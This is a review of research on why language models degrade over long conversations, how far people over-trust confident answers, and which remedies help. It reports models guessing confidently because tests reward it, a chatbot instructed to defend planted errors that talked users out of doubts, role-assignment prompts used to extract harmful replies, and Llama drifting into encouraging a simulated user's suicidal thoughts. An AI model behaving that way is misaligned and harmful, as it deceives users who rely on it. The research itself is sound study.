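Models lose 39% of their score on average when researchers reveal a task piece by piece, but in logs of real conversations they often do well with hardly any of the history. These results are compatible because a task revealed in pieces can't be solved without all of them, while more than a third of later messages in the logs stand alone and many others refer only to the previous exchange.

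A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every follow-up in the logs suffered the full 39% loss, and every new request suffered none. The average loss on later messages would then be

$$(1 - 0.364) \times 39\% \approx 25\%$$

It would be even smaller across all messages, because so many chats end after one turn. The same weakness can therefore look more serious in a simulation than in logs of real chats.

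Unlike sharded tasks, logs of real conversations rarely come with a known answer, so researchers rely on a judge model's preferences or the user's reaction. If neither the judge nor the user notices a mistake, the response counts as a success.

Simulations are realistic in one important way, because people do start with vague requests. Messages in the Claude.ai study averaged 2.74 on a scale from 1 (vague) to 6 (highly precise). But in 41% of those conversations, the user asked for the whole result at once, which was the lowest level on the scale for splitting up the work.

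Logs also don't track people who give up. In one WildChat conversation, a user was working with GPT-4 on a program that was supposed to always keep ten candidate solutions. After six successful turns, the user noticed that the program sometimes ended with only five or seven. GPT-4's first fix left two candidates, its second left eight, and its third left two again. The user then asked for a summary to paste into a new chat. In a log, that new chat would look like a separate conversation with an unusually clear first message. Shao and colleagues' count of restarts likewise excludes anyone who opened a new chat, and no log includes the people who stopped bringing such tasks to a model at all.

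An average over all logged chats may also misrepresent the conversations where errors do the most harm. On Claude.ai, conversations about tasks with no lasting consequences averaged 6.5 turns, while those about high-stakes work, such as contracts and regulatory filings, averaged 12.4. Users doing high-stakes work also wrote more precise requests and revealed slightly more of the context as they went along. Their conversations are closer to the simulated tasks than a typical chat is, at least in length.

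## Studies of how far people trust confident answers

Users have to notice an error before they can correct it. This becomes harder once the model has built on the error, because its later replies are consistent with it. In the warehouse example, the model subtracted correctly but started from a wrong count. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models also state invented facts as fluently as true ones, so users can't tell them apart by the wording. Entropy-based detectors also tend to miss errors that follow from an earlier one.

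### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trusting a model means expecting its answers to be good, while relying on it means using them, for example by pasting one into a report. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may also rely on a model to save time or effort, so a person with a deadline might use an answer that they partly doubt.

Over-reliance means acting on a model's answer when it is wrong. In one well-known case, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a model had invented. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer that is right. Suppose a user receives 100 answers, of which 70 are right:

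| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The rate of over-reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The rate of under-reliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Suppose the same user feels 95% sure of 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 70% sure of the other 40, of which 25 are right. The expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

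$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m \rvert = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.075 = 0.15$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. This user is too confident by 15 percentage points on average.

A user who felt 70% sure of each of 100 answers, 70 of them right, would have a calibration error of zero but no idea which 30 to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the user felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The user in this example scores 0.57.

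### Why models answer when they are unsure

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some factual errors arise in pre-training even if the training text contains no mistakes. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the pre-trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

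Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score even when the model is almost certainly wrong.

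A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a test should reward an answer only when the model is more than *t* sure, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of *p*.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
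|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column, so the model should answer only where the number is positive. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong also give no credit for asking the user to clarify. This may be one reason models in the sharded-task experiment answered before they had all the facts.

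The argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why the guesses sound so sure, since a program that reads only the chosen letter gives the same mark to "B" and "possibly B". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites an earlier suggestion that the confident tone comes partly from preference training, because people tend to prefer replies that sound certain.

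### How well people judge a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with each model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

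The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey to readers.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably contributed, since the researchers had picked ones that covered the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who had mostly asked a chatbot easier questions could reasonably expect better. The low AUC is stronger evidence because it does not depend on people's general expectations.

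In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase like "I am somewhat sure". People felt surer of an answer when its explanation was longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

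This could make errors in long conversations more persuasive. In the sharded-task experiment, the models' answers grew longer with each attempt, so a user might find the last answer the most convincing even when it still contained a wrong guess from the start.

People responded sensibly to the stated level of confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. They selected these ratings afterwards, so no participant had used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were also no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps, but a person without the relevant knowledge still can't replace it with a better one.

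### When a model expresses doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on such wording, from September 2023. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. One group saw these answers unchanged. For two other groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to half the answers, phrased either in the first person or impersonally. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

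| What participants saw | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

(These are estimates from a statistical model, so the last column is not the average of the other two.)

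Participants without AI reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those shown AI answers that expressed no doubt. First-person expressions of doubt raised accuracy, and participants searched more often when an answer contained one. Impersonal expressions of doubt improved accuracy by too little to rule out chance.

The researchers had chosen at random which answers would express doubt, so the warnings gave no information about which ones were wrong. The warnings seem to have worked by making people more careful, but this also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In the impersonal group, accuracy on the questions that the AI got right was 95% when its answer sounded sure and 83% when it expressed doubt.

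The results also show that trust and reliance can change separately. First-person doubt reduced people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but hardly changed their ratings of its competence and honesty. Impersonal doubt had no clear effect on either measure of trust, yet people agreed with 71% of answers with it, compared with 85% of answers without it.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 people judging each phrase. With a sample that small, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

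### Strong wording in different languages

Rathi and colleagues combined people's reliance on phrases that express confidence with language models' errors. They had GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, and prompted the models to include such a phrase. Human raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, sorted the phrases by whether they expressed weak, moderate or strong confidence. The overconfidence rate is the share of answers expressed with strong confidence that were wrong.

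To measure reliance, the study recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and each of French, German and Japanese. It left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 60 trivia questions, half in each of their two languages. Each question came with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. People relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average across the four languages.

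The researchers define over-reliance risk as

$$\text{risk} = \text{reliance rate} \times \text{overconfidence rate}$$

The table gives the results for the strongest and weakest models.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o, overconfidence | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o, risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
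| Llama 3.1 8B, overconfidence | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, risk | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The average risk is about 9% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper describes the second figure as people relying on incorrect responses 40% of the time, which is easy to misread. It means that out of every 100 strongly worded answers, whether right or wrong, a user would be expected to rely on 40 that are wrong.

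The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This was true by design, because participants never saw the answers, but real readers can reject an answer that looks absurd. The two rates also come from different kinds of question. For the weaker model, the risk mostly reflects poor accuracy. In German, 77% of Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers were wrong, the same share as for all its answers, so the strength of its wording was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

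German speakers relied less on strongly worded answers in German than in English, while Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was strong, moderate or weak. GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, but Japanese readers took those phrases less seriously and relied on many hedged answers. The risk measure covers only strong wording, so it may understate the risk in Japanese.

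Rathi and colleagues note that people relied even more on plain statements such as "The answer is…" than on strongly worded answers. Models normally write in this plain way, since they rarely express a level of confidence unless a user asks.

### Copying and checking during a task

In most of these experiments, people judged finished answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, instead recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

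The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's replies and instructed it to defend them if a user objected. For example, it would explain that matches are crucial on the moon. This resembles a conversation in which further questions only produce more support for an early error. The researchers measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors left in a participant's final text for the article and the trip, and by how much worse a participant did with the chatbot than without it for the rankings.

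The behaviour of people who relied too much differed in several ways:

- When planning the trip, they copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. People who avoided more of the errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
- When ranking items, some of them went back to the chatbot before every choice, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. More careful participants read its reply once and then completed the ranking themselves.
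- They skipped the period of careful reading with which some other participants began the article and the trip.

During the ranking task, nine people in a high over-reliance group paused, apparently in doubt, and asked the chatbot follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?". They then accepted its answer, even though the chatbot had made the error they were asking about. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me".

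The study can't show that these habits cause over-reliance. Copying whole paragraphs also copies any errors in them, so in two of the tasks the link between copying and over-reliance is partly built into the measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged shortcuts. They also searched for patterns in many ways, found 154 groups of similar behaviour and kept 54. One condition for keeping a group was that it predicted over-reliance in the test data, so the same data can't confirm how well the patterns would predict it in new users.

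Real chatbots often change their answers more readily than this one, but they also change correct answers, so asking the same model again is still a poor check.

### Who checks, and the effect of warmth

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave three right and three wrong answers. Participants could easily check the answers by clicking a button that opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the other half saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!".

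People mostly did the same thing for every question. Ordinary websites were visited by 82 people for all six questions and by 63 for none. Neither the style of the answer nor whether it was right predicted who would check. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it increased their agreement with wrong answers. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2:

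$$e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$$

Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

This effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, which the paper emphasises, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed the usual threshold. The simplest reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. With only six questions, one doubtful item can also affect the results. For the question about when a country first recognised internet access as a right, the answer treated as wrong was 2000, but Estonia gave it a legal basis that year and many sources accept the date.

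The warm and neutral answers here had the same content. Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, so a warm product could produce more errors and make users more likely to accept them.

Visiting ordinary websites to check answers had no measurable relation to accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people began with the chatbot's answer and stopped checking once they found one page that agreed with it. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers recommend this as a strategy. However, individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the difference may come from who chooses to use them.

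### When people reject correct answers

People can also lose accuracy by distrusting a model. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with it, even when it was right. Thirty-one people said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them, though most mentioned neither.

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also did no better by overruling the model. They chose the model's option on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite older research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations from a computer, sometimes because they have seen it make a mistake.

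Whether over-reliance or under-reliance costs more depends on how often the model is right. In the medical experiment of 2023, access to plain AI answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when the AI was right (from 77.9% to 88.5%) and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong (from 64.7% to 33.0%). If people behaved the same way whatever the system's accuracy *a*, the gains and losses would cancel when

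$$10.6\,a = 31.7\,(1-a)$$

which gives *a* = 75%. The AI in the experiment was right only half the time, so participants were better off without it. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would raise their accuracy from about 77% to 86%. First-person doubt lowers the break-even point to about 58%, because it reduces the harm from wrong answers without reducing the benefit of right ones.

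This estimate is rough, since the questions the AI got right also differed from those it got wrong. But many of these experiments use a chatbot that is wrong about half the time, which helps researchers measure over-reliance but exaggerates the harm of trusting a more accurate model. An average can still hide serious errors, since under the same assumptions a user of the 95% system would reject a wrong answer only a third of the time.

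### When users see a contradiction

Users could take a contradiction as a sign that one of the model's statements must be wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies or when the answers came with sources. The inconsistencies were inside a single explanation, where a reader can compare the two statements directly. In a conversation, the earlier statement may be dozens of messages back, and the user has to remember it.

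It is less clear whether trust also falls. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people who used ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. But the study compared two different tools, and ChatGPT's users might have trusted it even more if its answers had been consistent.

Few studies follow people over many turns, so the effect of repeated contradictions or of a long run of consistent errors is largely unknown. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants separate answers, and Rathi and colleagues showed only the openings of replies. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* could talk to the chatbot, but almost 60% never sent it a message. Those in the study by Liu and colleagues held conversations, but each task lasted at most 15 minutes. *I'm Not Sure, But…* warns that people may react differently when they use a system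 repeatedly. They might learn where it makes mistakes or stop noticing its expressions of doubt.

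## Trials of remedies

A trial of a remedy can also test a cause. If models fail because they overlook earlier messages, repeating those messages should restore their scores. If their own wrong guesses mislead them, removing the guesses should help more. For tasks that arrive in pieces, a remedy's gain means most as a share of the loss:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with remedy} - \text{sharded score}}{\text{full score} - \text{sharded score}}$$

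The full score comes from giving the whole task in one message, and the sharded score from giving one piece per turn.

### Repeating the request

Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of repetition on Python code, database queries, tool calls and maths. In one, the user ends by restating every piece. In the other, each message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds the new one.

| Model | One piece per turn | Repetition at every turn | Final recap | All pieces in one message | Original task |
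|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 |

The recap recovered 52% of the loss for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. Repetition at every turn recovered 18% and 31%, respectively. The paper gives a range of 15% to 20% for repetition, which fits only GPT-4o. The recap has an advantage because it gives the model a second turn with complete information. But a chat product can't rely on it, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

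Overlooked messages can't be the whole problem. A conversation ends at the first correct answer, so GPT-4o needed the recap only in the 41% of conversations where it had failed. The recap led to a correct answer in about 43% of these. Given the same list of pieces in a new chat, GPT-4o fails only 9% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on tasks that had needed the recap, a new chat would have solved at least 78% of those tasks. Something in the old conversation therefore still hurt performance after the recap, most likely the model's earlier answers.

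*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the loss to the model's inability to tell which earlier messages matter. At the last turn, the method gives the model the whole history, with a relevance score and a label of "confirmed" or "uncertain" for each message. It recovered 47% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini, 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% for Llama 3.3 70B, about as much as a recap did.

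The labels themselves may contribute little. In the paper's worked example, a maths problem about a dance class, the method applies the label "uncertain" to the question the model has to answer. Accuracy was 68.0% with the real scores and 60.8% with random ones, but this comparison used only 25 maths problems and one model.

### Why a lower temperature does little

If random sampling caused the differences between runs, setting the temperature to 0 should remove most of them. Laban and colleagues measured unreliability, the gap in points between the best and worst runs, at different temperatures.

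| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| One piece per turn, simulated user at 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| One piece per turn, simulated user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature worked well for single messages but much less well in conversations. A different word in the first reply changes the context for every later reply, and it can change what the user says next. Commercial services are not quite repeatable even at temperature 0, so some small differences always remain, and they can grow over the many turns of a conversation.

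A lower temperature also can't correct an error that the model makes most of the time. Keeping the most common of several answers has a similar limit, because it removes only occasional slips. When Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B at each turn of the running-sum task, accuracy improved only slightly.

### Starting a new chat

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. The best evidence for this advice comes from the condition in which the model received all the pieces of the request in one message. This recovered 94% of the loss for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-4o-mini.

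That list contained only what the user had said. A summary written by the model could also include the model's guesses, such as the insurance in the physical-therapy example, and carry the error into the new chat. Users can avoid this by deleting anything they didn't say, but they first have to notice that the conversation has gone wrong.

Software can do the rewriting instead. In a method cited by Setti and colleagues, a second model turns the conversation into one complete request. With this method, GPT-4o-mini averaged 76.8 on tool calls, maths and code, recovering 72% of the loss measured against Setti and colleagues' baseline. The percentage is approximate because the scores come from separate experiments. The method also needs two or three extra model calls and records of past interactions.

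*ERGO* (2025) automates the decision to restart a conversation. It monitors the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and when this exceeds a threshold, it rewrites the conversation as a single prompt and sends that to a new copy of the model with no memory of earlier turns. Since entropy-based detectors tend to miss errors that follow an earlier one, the reset may come too late or not at all. OpenAI's service returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which makes the entropy estimate less precise for short replies.

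### Removing or checking earlier replies

A sliding window gives the model only the most recent turns of the conversation. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. But in the dinner chat, a window of three turns would have dropped the mention of the nut allergy long before the model planned Sunday's meal.

A short record of the important facts avoids this problem. Şenol's verified summaries kept accuracy much higher, and one-sentence summaries of the model's replies worked well in logs of real chats. But a summary helps only if it is correct and keeps the right details.

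Handa and Azad found that document search improved answers, but scores still fell with every search method when the question was split across several messages. The method that scored best when the whole question came in one message lost the most points.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. They had less to gain because earlier errors did not affect them in this task.

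### Training on the model's own single-message answers

Chen and colleagues trained models to depend less on their earlier replies. The method uses the model's behaviour when it receives the whole task at once as a guide, or "anchor", for its behaviour in a conversation:

1. GPT-4o splits school maths problems into pieces, and the model works through them in conversations.
2. The researchers keep only the conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the whole problem in one message.
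3. The model writes a group of *G* possible last replies to each conversation.
4. Each reply receives a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward for a reply of *n* tokens is

$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the anchor, where $p_t$ is the probability that the original model would give to token *t* if it had the whole problem in one message. For a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.71 after the cube root is taken. If *G* is 8, the anchor adds 0.09 to the reward and can never add more than 1/8, so a correct reply always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The anchor would add little for a reply about insurance, because nothing in the full problem suggests insurance.

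The table gives average accuracy for four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In the last row, the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong figures and then corrects them.

| Task | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in pieces | 59.3% | 72.2% | 78.1% |
| Code in pieces | 26.1% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Maths with corrections | 66.8% | 76.8% | 77.6% |

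Most of the improvement in maths came from training on conversations with a reward for correct answers. The anchor added about six points when the problem came in pieces but less than one when the user made corrections.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B kept an average of 55% of its single-message performance on four tasks. Training raised this to 74%, recovering 44% of the loss. In maths, the loss disappeared. The trained models still followed good earlier reasoning closely but followed bad reasoning less, which supports the idea that relying indiscriminately on earlier replies was part of the problem.

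A rival method trains the model to wait for enough information before answering, and it reached 76% on the same measure. When Chen and colleagues told their own trained model to wait too, it reached 77%. Combining the two remedies therefore adds little, perhaps because a model that doesn't answer early has no early answer to rely on. Waiting can't help when the user begins with a complete but mistaken request.

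Another rival method, which trains models to ask questions, did not help. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43% in maths after that training, compared with 44% before it and 65% with the anchor method. The simulated user eventually supplied every detail, so asking questions had little benefit in this test. With the anchor method, the score on single-message maths fell slightly, from 78.2% to 75.4%. The anchor method also depends on the model being able to solve the task from a single message.

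### Training a model to keep notes

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to replace the conversation history with notes. At each turn, the model receives the question, its current notes and one new piece, then rewrites the notes in at most 256 tokens. After the last piece, it answers from the question and the notes alone. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every earlier rewriting step shares it equally. The researchers had a model split the training problems into pieces, because the original sharded tasks had taken hours of manual work.

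On school maths problems, accuracy with notes rose from 20% to 80% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 37% to 88% for Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model. On harder problems that were not in the training data, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 26% to 64%. Four irrelevant passages between turns reduced its accuracy to 44%, but a version trained with irrelevant text scored 57%.

When the trained models received the full history instead of their notes, they also beat models trained on full histories by 15 to 36 points. A long history therefore can't be the whole cause of the original loss, since these models could handle one after training.

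Some of the gain may come from learning to reason briefly. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 5% of the harder problems when replies were limited to 512 tokens and 26% when the limit was 1,024, so the limit itself was causing failures. The setting also differs from a real chat because the question appears at every turn and the model writes only notes until the end, whereas a user expects a useful reply each time.

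*MAIGO* (2026) also uses sharded tasks but trains the model with cleaned versions of its conversation history. Part of the training uses complete prompts to preserve the model's ability to answer single messages.

### Reminding a model of its role

Leins and colleagues tested reminders in 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, after messages 8, 16 and 24 of each 28-message conversation. Others came only when the student's symptom score, which runs from 0 to 54, had moved more than about four points from its starting value.

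| Reminder | Timing | Score at start | Score at end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| Two sentences | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Full role description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Full role description | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

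The content of a reminder mattered more than its timing. For one type of reminder, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. The paper reports that these reminders slowed the decline by 87%, but that figure excludes the steep drop before the first reminder. Over the whole conversation, the loss was 61% smaller than without reminders.

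Even the 61% figure may overstate the improvement in role-playing, because the model that wrote the instructions saw the student's rating on each item of the questionnaire, and the researchers measured the result with the same questionnaire.

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points between checks when there was no reminder, but hardly changed when there was one. The intervals without a reminder include the steep early drop, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the result suggests that a reminder works mainly while it is in the context.

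### Resetting the assistant's character

Ding and colleagues tried a single reminder in long coding sessions. Their "anchor" text (unrelated to the training method of the same name) is about 78 tokens long. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and includes an example of a one-line command. The reminder restored the cautious assistant style almost completely in nearly all of the 23 models.

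The test made this easy, because the text includes the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences" and the researchers then asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best. On four other strict output formats, the text raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo text with the same structure that didn't mention character raised it just as much. A short interruption of almost any kind may make a model follow instructions more carefully.

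When the context fills up, a coding agent may replace old text with a summary, a step called compaction. Across 169 compactions, average drift changed by only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3. If the length of the session alone had caused the drift, shortening the context should have reduced it.

### Limiting a model's activations

Lu and colleagues intervened inside the model to stop it from moving too far from its assistant character. At selected layers, they replaced the activations *h* with

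$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on it. If the threshold τ is 10, the formula moves a position of 7 up to 10 and leaves a position of 12 unchanged.

The researchers applied this limit on leaving the assistant character to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that assign the model a role to obtain harmful answers, the share of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best one from these same results, so new tests might show some decline. None of the four tests measured fiction or role-play, where the limit seems most likely to do harm.

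There is less evidence on gradual drift, only a few example conversations. In one, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, Llama responded to the user's distress by suggesting contact with other people.

The method requires access to a model's activations, so ordinary users can't apply it to a commercial chatbot. Lu and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models or the most capable commercial models. Ding and colleagues report that adjusting activations along one axis failed to restore the assistant style after a coding session, so such adjustments may not work for every form of drift.

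### The remedies compared

The gains in this table use different measures, so they do not form a ranking.

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Measured gain | Models tested | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final recap | Overlooked messages | 44–52% of the loss | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Nobody knows which turn will be last |
| Repetition at every turn | Overlooked messages | 18–31% of the loss | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Earlier wrong answers stay in the context |
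| Relevance labels | Unclear importance of messages | 44–52% of the loss | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Little evidence that the labels themselves matter |
| Temperature of 0 | Random draws | Unreliability from 41 to 32 points in GPT-4o, no gain in GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Small differences still grow over several turns |
| New chat with all the user's details | Everything left over from the old chat | 93–94% of the loss | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | The user must notice the failure and list the details correctly |
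| Sliding window | The model's own errors | Accurate for more turns | Gemma3 12B | Deletes older facts that the task may need |
| Self-checking | Uncorrected errors | Early gain in Gemma3, almost none in Qwen3 | Gemma3, Qwen3 reasoning models | Checks use up the context and contain errors |
| Single-message anchor training | Reliance on earlier replies | 44% of the loss in Qwen2.5-7B | Five models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | The model must be able to solve the task from one message |
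| Training to keep notes | Long, scattered history | School maths from 37% to 88% in Qwen3-4B | Two Qwen models | The user gets no useful reply until the end |
| Role reminders | Fading role | 20–34% less decline, or 61% with specific instructions | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 35B | The effect fades once the reminder is gone |
| Short anchor text | Change of style after real work | Almost complete return to the assistant style | 23 models | The text gives away the expected answers |
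| Limit on activations | Movement away from the assistant character | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Needs access to activations, and its effect on role-play is unknown |
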